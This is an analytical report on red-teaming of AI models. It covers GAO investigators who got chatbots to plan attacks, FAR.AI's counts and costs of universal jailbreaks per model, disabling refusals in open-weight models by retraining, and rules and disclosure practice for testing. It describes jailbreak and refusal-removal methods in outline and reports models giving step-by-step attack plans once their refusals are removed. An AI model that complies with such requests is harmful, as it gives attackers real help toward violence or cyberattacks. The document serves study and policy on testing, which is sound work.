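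OpenAI's figures show how a good average can hide a serious failure. Brinsa reports that the company reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses to the investigators and found that three, less than 1%, fell short of its current policy. A reviewer who read 30 of them at random would have had about a 75% chance of seeing none of the three. GAO judged the information as a whole instead of one answer at a time. OpenAI and GAO could both be right by their own standards, but someone trying to prevent an attack should care more about the plan as a whole.

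Some enforcement came too late to keep the information from the investigators. One company suspended the covert account after the test had ended, and two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day, though GAO could not tell whether the deletions were safeguards or errors. Suspending an account after an attacker has a plan can still help if the company also alerts the police. But GAO's tests finished within hours, which left little time for monitoring to work.

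Anthropic told GAO that it could not verify the findings but took them seriously. It accepted that persistent testers can extract harmful material from a chatbot, and said it designs its safeguards assuming that any one of them can fail. Google pointed out that GAO had tested older models. OpenAI acknowledged that work remained, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that all four companies said they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. That is plausible, but GAO's tests cannot confirm it because they covered only the earlier versions.

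### What the tests imply about testing before release

The companies told GAO that they continually test their systems, but investigators could still exploit weaknesses in them in less than 12 hours with common techniques. A developer's statement that its model passed internal testing is therefore weak evidence that the model will resist a persistent person, at least one who wants help planning a conventional attack.

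GAO's results do not show whether the companies' own testers missed these weaknesses or found them and considered them tolerable. The second is realistic because developers save their strongest safeguards for biological and chemical weapons. For the same reason, the results are weak evidence of how well the safeguards for biology would hold.

GAO's results also give only a rough idea of how often such an attempt would succeed. ABC News reports that the investigators ran the experiment once on each platform. All four attempts succeeded, but that would happen about one time in 20 even if each had only a 47% chance. By the same standard that gives the 3/n bound, the results rule out only success rates below about 47%. They also cannot show which company has the best safeguards, because the platforms faced different scenarios and GAO kept their names secret.

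GAO also could not tell whether testing before release had any effect, because it would have needed versions of the same chatbots that nobody had red-teamed. The failure of the prewritten prompts hints that earlier testing helped, since developers can train their models to resist published attacks, but the models might have refused those prompts anyway. Repeating the procedure on the current versions, several times per platform and with both scenarios, would show whether the companies' improvements work against people who adapt.

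## Risks that remain when one model passes its tests

Even a perfect test result applies only to the model tested, with the safeguards and tools it had at the time. If one chatbot refuses a request, an attacker can try another, download a model and remove its refusals, or wait a few months for a more capable model or a new jailbreak.

### Switching to a weaker model

In July 2026, FAR.AI measured how much an attacker could gain by switching models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers attacked four closed models with requests in five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. They collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly from public sources. A program generated 1,000 random combinations, and an experienced red-teamer designed another 500. The researchers tried each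 combination on a few requests and tested the promising ones on more, up to 72 per field. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on at least three quarters of the requests in at least one field.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert designs | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
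| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The costs assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software. Someone without it would have to build something similar or work by hand, so the ranking of the models is more informative than the dollar amounts. FAR.AI had no successes against the two strongest models, so it used the rule of three to calculate a lower limit of $14,000.

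FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, says that the $58 attack worked in every field. But the full report required success in only one field, and its random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. Switching models therefore seems to help an attacker less in biology, where developers have worked hardest on safeguards, than in the other four fields.

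The comparison probably understates how vulnerable the models are, and the announcement describes the results as "a floor". FAR.AI used only fixed attacks, not ones that adapt to a model's answers, which tend to work better against well-defended models. Its automated judge also missed about 24% of the successes that people identified in a sample. However, the researchers did not check whether the answers were accurate or would have helped anyone, so $58 is the price of getting past the safeguards, not of a usable attack plan.

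AISI has also found large differences between developers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's testing, Davies (2025) said his team took about 30 minutes to break some developers' latest models and about five hours to break others.

Differences in safeguards between models limit what one careful developer can achieve. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of getting past the safeguards of a well-defended model and a 60% chance with a poorly defended one. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the models are equally capable and the two attempts are independent.

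| Situation | Attacker tries one model at random | Attacker tries both |
|---|---|---|
| Original safeguards | 40% | 68% |
| Better model improves from 20% to 10% | 35% | 64% |
| Weaker model improves from 60% to 20% | 20% | 36% |

If an attacker tries both models, halving the better model's failure rate barely changes their chance of success, but bringing the weaker model up to the better one's standard nearly halves it. Improving the weaker model may also be easier, since FAR.AI says other developers already use defences against every weakness it found.

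In practice the models may not be equally capable, so an attacker who switches may get worse help. Suppose the best model would raise the chance of a successful attack from 0.1% to 0.3%, and a poorly guarded rival would raise it to 0.25%. A perfect safeguard on the best model removes all the uplift for an attacker who gives up, but only a quarter of it for one who switches. If the rival would raise the chance only to 0.15%, the safeguard removes three quarters of the uplift even for an attacker who switches. Strong safeguards are therefore most valuable while a model is well ahead of its rivals.

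### Models that anyone can retrain

An attacker can also switch to an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. Some open-weight models, such as the one that failed 44% of Scale AI's cyber requests, already have weak safeguards.

In April 2026, researchers funded by the US Department of Homeland Security showed members of Congress how a model responds when its refusals are disabled. Nickel (2026), in *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of ‘jailbroken’ AI*, reports that the researchers had asked an ordinary model and an altered one to plan an attack on a public celebration. The ordinary model refused, while the altered one gave step-by-step instructions. The committee that hosted the event says the researchers have found that extremists are increasingly using such models. The demonstration is good evidence that the altered model's refusals had been disabled, but not that its instructions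 would have worked.

Most users don't need the skill to alter a model themselves. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a professional team can remove the safeguards once and publish the result for everyone else. The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and the Chinese developer Z.AI. They expect well-resourced attackers to benefit most from the largest models, which need expensive hardware. A lone novice is more likely to run a smaller, less capable model.

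*Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's study of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, warns that a jailbreak can keep working indefinitely on copies that people have already downloaded. Open weights may also make closed models less safe. Bengio and colleagues note that an attacker can look for weaknesses in an open model and then use them against a similar closed one, whose developer might have noticed if the attacker had searched that model directly.

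Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive retraining, so far with limited success. Tse and colleagues report that training on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone the effects of some methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why such defences erode as an attacker continues to train the model. The attacker wants a model that complies with harmful requests and keeps its other abilities. A defence therefore works if retraining either fails to produce harmful help or ruins those other abilities. The attacker chooses the data, the method and the length of training, so a defence that holds at first may fail later.

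Testers learn little about what a determined attacker could do with an open-weight model by checking whether it refuses harmful requests at release. To find out, they have to retrain the model as an attacker might and then measure its abilities.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI did this in 2025 before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for answering harmful requests, which reduced its refusal rate to nearly zero while preserving its general abilities.

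They then tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in two fields. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and to find errors they had planted in laboratory protocols. For hacking, they trained it on 264 practice challenges.

The biology training helped considerably, but the model still scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests. It was also worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. It did about as well as o3 on average on four outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio. The hacking training made little difference. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and no model, including o3, could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints.

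OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High threshold, and its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained gpt-oss was also below it. That is only partly reassuring, because o3 outperformed 94% of specialists on virology troubleshooting.

Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models. On most of the biology tests, at least one of those models already did about as well as the version OpenAI planned to release. The researchers concluded that the release would add only a little to the existing risk. They had not retrained the other models, so the comparison may have exaggerated the retrained gpt-oss's lead.

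METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine, but it did not fully carry out one that METR considered urgent, to publish clear criteria for classifying a model as High. The company said it had set thresholds for biology in advance but did not reveal them, so outsiders have to trust its statement that the model fell below them. METR's review also did not cover whether OpenAI should release the weights.

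The study was much more informative than a test of refusals, but it could not find the true worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools were simple. They also did not restore the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the pre-training data. An attacker with more data, better tools and the filtered material might get further, as might one who used a method invented later.

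### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, took a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model became better at hacking during training, although the company had not set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot attributed the increase to security-related material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, and it removed both when training the version it would release.

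Moonshot measured the effect by comparing the released version with one whose training had included the material. Each task was to write a working attack on a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel, and the models had up to three attempts per task. The version trained on the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

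The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still improved on K3 by 48 percentage points, compared with 57 without the removal, so the removal reduced the gain by only about a sixth. An attacker who wanted the lost ability could also switch to the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test. Moonshot's comparison does not show how easily someone could train the missing skills back into the model.

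K3.1 Pro is also a warning that further training can add a lot to a model's abilities. Moonshot AI made it by giving K3 much more post-training, according to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. OpenAI had found that extra training hardly improved gpt-oss at hacking, whereas Moonshot more than doubled K3's score. Moonshot may well have spent more than OpenAI's imagined attacker could, and it was also improving the model's general abilities. Even so, testers who had retrained K3 for a few weeks could have badly underestimated what its weights would make possible.

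Government testers at CAISI also found that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attack code. This beat the previous best open-weight model, but The Decoder reports in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* that K3 was still well behind the leading American systems.

By December, the open-weight model K3.1 Pro had caught up with Claude Mythos 5, a leading closed model from June. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. No open-weight model had reached this level before. On one range, K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). That difference is too small to show which model is better. Neither model completed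 the hardest range, and K3.1 Pro did not refuse any requests.

In June, the US government forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline over a single jailbreak. Five months later, anyone with the necessary hardware could download a model that did about as well as Mythos 5 on these ranges and use it without a jailbreak. AISI estimated in July that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at offensive cyber tasks, and the new results suggest the gap has stayed about the same. Against cyberattacks, safeguards on a closed model therefore give defenders only a few months before an open-weight model is about as capable.

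### The case for releasing weights

People can accept all of this and still argue that open release does more good than harm. Moonshot says that open models help people who maintain old software, which rarely gets a security review. During an attack, a defender can use such a model without depending on an outside company. It also won't redirect legitimate security work to a weaker model, which Fable 5's cyber safeguards do.

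Open release also lets outsiders check a developer's claims. Anyone with enough computing power could repeat OpenAI's worst-case study on gpt-oss, but outsiders would need Anthropic's permission to do the same with Fable 5. Safety researchers already rely on open-weight models in their work. FAR.AI, for example, used them to help rate the requests in its comparison because closed models often refused.

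Defenders of open release also argue that a new model adds little risk if attackers can already download an equivalent. Moonshot's own results support this for writing attack code. V4.1-Flash scored higher than K3.1 Pro, so withholding K3.1 Pro would have denied attackers little. The argument is weaker for attacks on whole networks, because AISI found that K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on its new ranges. Wallace and colleagues made the same argument for gpt-oss but warned that small advances add up.

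Tse and colleagues would therefore require more testing as a model approaches or passes the best closed models, and only light checks for a model well behind them. This seems sensible, because most open-weight releases have close equivalents, and a mistake would matter most with the few that don't.

### Changes after release

Closed models can also become more dangerous after testing, for example when developers connect them to new tools. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of gpt-oss's improvement in biology to the browser and the removal of refusals. A browser can also weaken the protection from filtering training data, because a model may be able to look up dangerous information it never learned.

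Models are also taking on longer tasks. FAR.AI sent each model a single message, sometimes with scripted follow-ups, and did not let it use tools or work by itself. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how well the same safeguards would hold during hours of independent work.

An update can improve a model's safeguards in one field but not in others. FAR.AI's expert-designed attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. A retest of biology alone would have made the new version look much safer. Customers can also weaken a model's refusals by accident when they retrain it for an ordinary purpose. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever a developer makes a material change to a model's training, design or tools, or to how it releases the model.

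Attackers keep learning even if the product doesn't change. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in FAR.AI's comparison, yet Gleave reports that someone has used a universal jailbreak to make it help with cyberattacks. Davies said that his team's attacks become more sophisticated each time the defences improve. If 1,000 people each spend two hours trying to get past a new model's safeguards, together they will spend about twice as long as the participants in Fable 5's bug bounty did.

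### What developers can do after release

Monitoring shows developers real attackers' goals and methods, which testers can only guess. It also makes switching between services riskier, because an attacker who tries several will probably fail on some first. If three well-guarded services each have an independent 20% chance of detecting the attacker, the chance that at least one does is 49%. Detection only helps if the developer who notices the attacker warns the others or the police before the attacker succeeds elsewhere.

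The developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor its users, so Tse and colleagues suggest looking for indirect evidence of misuse, such as abuse of similar hosted services and altered copies of the model on public websites. They accept that these methods miss much of the misuse.

A bug bounty that continues after release can uncover attacks that did not exist during testing. Once an open-weight model's weights are public, though, a bounty report can improve only the next version, so the developer gains most from a bounty that runs before release.

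Staged access limits the damage from risks the tests missed. Z.AI first let vetted security partners examine its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings, then offered it more widely through its own service. It published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. While a model is available only as a service, the developer can still decide to keep the weights private.

The hosted stage has to be long enough for outsiders to test the model and for the developer to act on what they find. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November, 12 days later. AISI published its comparison of K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 on 8 December, when the weights were already public.

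## Who does the testing and what follows from it

AISI's comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 came too late to affect the release of the weights. Even a well-run test does little good if the developer has already decided or if nobody has to act on the result. A test's value depends on who runs it, what the developer lets them see, how long they have, and whether a bad result can delay the release.

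### Independence and access

A developer's own red team has the best access. Its members can test a model during training, switch off its safeguards, read the records of earlier tests and question the engineers who built the classifiers. They can also raise problems early, when they are easier to fix. But they work for a company that may lose money if a release is delayed, and the people who decide on the release are usually their bosses. If the team reports that it found nothing serious, outsiders cannot tell whether it searched thoroughly or whether a manager overruled its judgment of what was serious.

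Hired specialists bring knowledge that the company lacks, especially about weapons. But the company picks them, decides what they test and for how long, and often controls what they can publish. The biosecurity specialist David Relman found one company's changes insufficient but had no power to demand more. He has not named the company, so its customers can't take his opinion into account. Testing firms that hope for another contract also have a reason to soften their criticism.

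Government institutes do not need the developer's money, and they may know things that no company does. The correct answer to a question about a weapon can be a state secret, which makes it hard for anyone without a security clearance to grade a model's answer. However, American and British institutes have relied on developers to give them access to models, and an institute that embarrassed a developer might lose access to its next model. Government institutes also answer to politicians, who may have their own reasons to want a company to succeed or fail.

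Independent researchers can choose their own questions and publish what they find, unless they have signed an agreement not to. They usually see only the released product and know little about how its safeguards work. This realistically reflects what an attacker faces, but makes it hard to tell whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or is only refusing to show it. Independent researchers cannot delay a release, though they can embarrass the developer afterwards.

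In embedded assessment, outsiders work inside a developer for a time, with access close to an employee's, to try to combine independence with access. They can examine internal systems, ask staff what worries them, and check whether the safeguards the company describes are actually on. An outsider who could inspect Anthropic's internal settings might have noticed the eleven-month lapse in its bioweapon filters. AISI's work with OpenAI in 2025 came close to embedded assessment, with deep access and weekly meetings.

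Embedded assessors can gradually lose their independence. They depend on the company for access, get to know the people they are assessing, and will probably have to sign a confidentiality agreement. Their conclusions are more credible if they choose what to examine and can publish their overall judgement without the company's approval, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. Even then, the company can ignore them unless it has agreed beforehand to wait for their verdict.

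### American testing agreements

No law required developers to accept the American and British tests described so far. The rules in force in December 2026 vary in how much they require.

| Rule | Must developers test? | Who sees the results? | What does a bad result trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US testing agreements | No | The developer and US officials | Nothing automatic |
| US executive order of June 2026 | No | The developer and US officials | Nothing in the order itself |
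| California's SB 53 | Only as their own policies promise | The public, in summary | Whatever their own policies promise |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for the most capable general-purpose models | The developer and, on request, the EU's AI Office | A duty to reduce the risk, which the European Commission can enforce |

The American agreements began in August 2024 with Anthropic and OpenAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with safeguards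 reduced or removed. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

Developers differ in what they give government testers. Rozen and Godoy report in *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft* that Anthropic had given CAISI unreleased models and detailed documentation of known weaknesses. Microsoft promised to build shared datasets and methods with the government's scientists but did not specify which models they would assess. We can therefore infer little about how thoroughly CAISI tested a particular model from the fact that it has an agreement with the developer.

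NIST describes the agreements as a way of "driving voluntary product improvements" and mentions no power to stop a release. Its count of 40 evaluations is evidence that CAISI has been active, but in its announcement NIST doesn't say how many models did badly or what their developers changed. The fixes OpenAI and Anthropic made after CAISI's tests in 2025 are better evidence that the arrangement works, at least with companies that want to cooperate.

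### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The government then helps choose those partners.

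Thirty days is much longer than AISI's first round of tests on Fable 5. But the threshold concerns only cyber abilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but dangerous in biology would not qualify. The order also states that its section on model releases does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval before release.

Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have required licenses without an existing statute or a new law from Congress. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used its existing export control powers to force Fable 5 offline. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it was based on neither a formal testing process nor an agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release.

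The next large release, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, went only to a small group of partners when it launched on 26 June. OpenAI said the government had requested this. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the framework is voluntary "in name only". The think tank is left-leaning and critical of the administration, and it can only infer that OpenAI agreed because of what had happened to Anthropic. Still, a developer that had just seen the government shut down a competitor's product would have found it hard to refuse. The think tank also concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

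The administration finished the framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and it was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters for red-teaming because, if developers could not share unreleased models with Britain, they would lose testing by Britain's AISI, which has found weaknesses that other testers missed.

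Secrecy also favours large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out when the government previewed the framework, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants it published. There are good reasons to keep test questions secret, since a developer could train a model on them and some would reveal dangerous knowledge. Those reasons do not apply to the rules on who tests a model, for how long, and what result would lead officials to ask for a delay. Unless those rules are public, a developer does not know what it has to fix. It may also avoid writing a candid report if it expects the report to lead to a sudden ban.

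### California's SB 53

California relies mainly on public disclosure. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework that describes how they set capability thresholds, what safeguards they apply, and how they use third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part.

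The law does not require developers to use outside evaluators. A company could apparently comply by disclosing that it used none. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required annual third-party audits, starting in 2030, to check whether developers were following their own safety protocols. The final law does not require these audits.

A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document or makes a misleading statement about its risks. Only the state's attorney general can sue. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company large enough to fall under these rules. A developer that promises little in its framework also has fewer ways to violate it. If a model does badly in testing, the law doesn't require the company to hold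 it back unless the company has committed to doing so.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A model's expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon counts, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A criminal who closely directs a model through a break-in would therefore probably fall outside the definition, even though the evidence of misuse is strongest for computer crime.

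The definition also excludes information that people can get in much the same form from sources other than AI models. In effect, California's baseline is what people can find without AI, so a developer cannot excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a competitor's model gives the same one. But if a tester finds a universal jailbreak, that would not by itself be a "critical safety incident", which developers must report to the state within 15 days, because in most cases the law requires that harm has already happened.

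### The EU AI Act

The European Union makes red-teaming compulsory for some models. *Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing. The European Commission describes systemic risk as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact. According to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, these duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, along with duties to notify the Commission of such models and to report incidents.

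*Recital 114*, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, adds that providers should evaluate a model, in particular before first placing it on the market. It allows either internal or independent external testing, as appropriate. Article 55 therefore requires a provider to look for weaknesses as an attacker would, but does not require the testers to be independent.

The EU AI Act does not set a pass mark for models. A provider that finds a systemic risk must assess and reduce it, and can use an approved code of practice to show that it has met its duties. A provider that follows neither the code nor a European standard must convince the Commission that its own approach is adequate. Officials must keep the information they receive confidential, which protects trade secrets but means the public has to rely on their judgement. The Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or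 recall a model, and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are much stronger than California's, but a bad test result does not automatically trigger them.

### Testing as reassurance

A company can mention red-teaming to reassure the public without revealing whether it made the model any safer. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer et al., 2024) raises this concern and warns that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". It found that exercises differed in their targets, testers, resources and the decisions their results informed, and that their purpose was often vague. A statement that a model "underwent red-teaming" could describe two weeks of work by weapons specialists or one afternoon with a list of old prompts.

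Selective reporting can make even good tests misleading. Suppose a model has a serious weakness, and a developer hires five outside teams, each with a 40% chance of finding it. The chance that at least one team finds nothing is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. A developer that published only its most favourable result could almost always publish an accurate report of a test that found no weakness. Readers can guard against this only if they know how many tests the developer commissioned. The summaries that California requires should help, as long as companies include the bad results.

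The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more broadly that people should not have to accept AI systems on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". Developers' safety frameworks are supposed to supply part of that evidence.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, which is the purpose of open-ended red-teaming. Their frameworks concentrate on familiar harms, such as weapons and hacking. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and seven of the twelve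 scored zero on involving internal auditors.

Companies with low marks may still test well, because Stelling and colleagues graded written commitments, and a company may do open-ended red-teaming without having promised it. They also concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field, compared with industries that have managed risk for decades. But a company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, so the field's youth does not fully explain the low scores. The vague wording matters more now that California can penalise a developer for breaking its framework, because a company that says only that it "may consider" pausing development cannot break that commitment.

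Developers reply that publishing more would help attackers. This is true of working jailbreaks and of many details about classifiers. California lawmakers accepted this argument and let developers redact documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. This seems a reasonable compromise, since developers must keep the full version for five years and, as far as they safely can, describe what kind of material they removed and why. Attackers would learn little from how many hours testers spent, who paid them, or whether their findings delayed the release.

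### The dispute over disclosure

Secrecy causes a different problem for people who find a jailbreak but don't work for the developer. Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, argued in August 2026 that they often have no safe way to report it. If they post it online, criminals can use it before the developer fixes it, but if they keep quiet, the developer may never learn of it.

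Among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete reporting routes. For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, both used bounty programmes that researchers had to apply to join. Participants signed confidentiality agreements and submitted their findings to the company, which graded them by criteria the participants could not see. Anthropic's terms forbade participants to disclose jailbreaks without its permission, even after it had fixed them. It was also unclear whether participants could warn a competitor if they found that the same jailbreak worked on its model.

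Other developers offered less. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from any programmes they had for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to the safety address of xAI, as SpaceXAI was then called, with evidence that it had produced guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. One case can't show how the company treats reports in general, but this one was serious enough to deserve a proper answer.

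Google replied that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool because fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, and that users can report bad answers within its products. Gleave and Barton-Cooper dispute the first point because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They also tried the buttons for reporting an answer but found no way to describe the method that produced it. Some weaknesses may take a long time to repair, as Google says, which is a reason for it to hear about them sooner.

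Confidentiality has a legitimate purpose while a jailbreak still works. The critics accept this and would let companies keep harmful answers and full prompts secret, but they object to permanent silence. In computer security, researchers usually agree to wait a few months while the company repairs a flaw, and may then publish. A permanent ban protects the company's reputation more than its customers. The company also has an incentive to grade findings as minor, so that it can keep telling people its model withstood outside testing. It may prefer not to acknowledge a report at all, since a written record of a known danger could help someone sue it later.

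The critics also have an interest in the outcome, since both work with people who look for jailbreaks and would benefit from more credit and better pay for such work. But Anthropic has since shown that a more open arrangement is practical. After the suspension of Fable 5, it opened a channel where anyone can report cyber jailbreaks of that model without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers may warn other affected companies, and may publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic. Reports are unpaid, and the channel excludes biological and chemical weapons.

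Gleave and Barton-Cooper want developers to adopt similar rules for every serious kind of misuse, publish their grading criteria and let independent experts hear appeals. For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would check who was submitting a report, grade the jailbreak by a common standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited period for repairs, the researcher could publish and collect a bounty funded by the developers. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks it received for each model, how severe they were, and how long each took to fix.

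The model for reporting flaws in AI systems is the CERT Coordination Center, which has passed reports of software flaws between researchers and companies since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released a tool called FLARE-AI that sends reports about AI systems into the same process. Developers can still choose not to respond. The June executive order also created a clearinghouse, but it coordinates the search for flaws in ordinary software and does not deal with jailbreaks.

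An AI clearinghouse would hold a collection of working jailbreaks that criminals and foreign intelligence services would want to steal. If developers funded it, they could threaten to withdraw their money. Open-weight models pose a harder problem, because a waiting period before publication makes sense only if somebody can repair the flaw before it ends. Copies already downloaded stay vulnerable, so the clearinghouse might have to keep some methods secret permanently and publish only the statistics.
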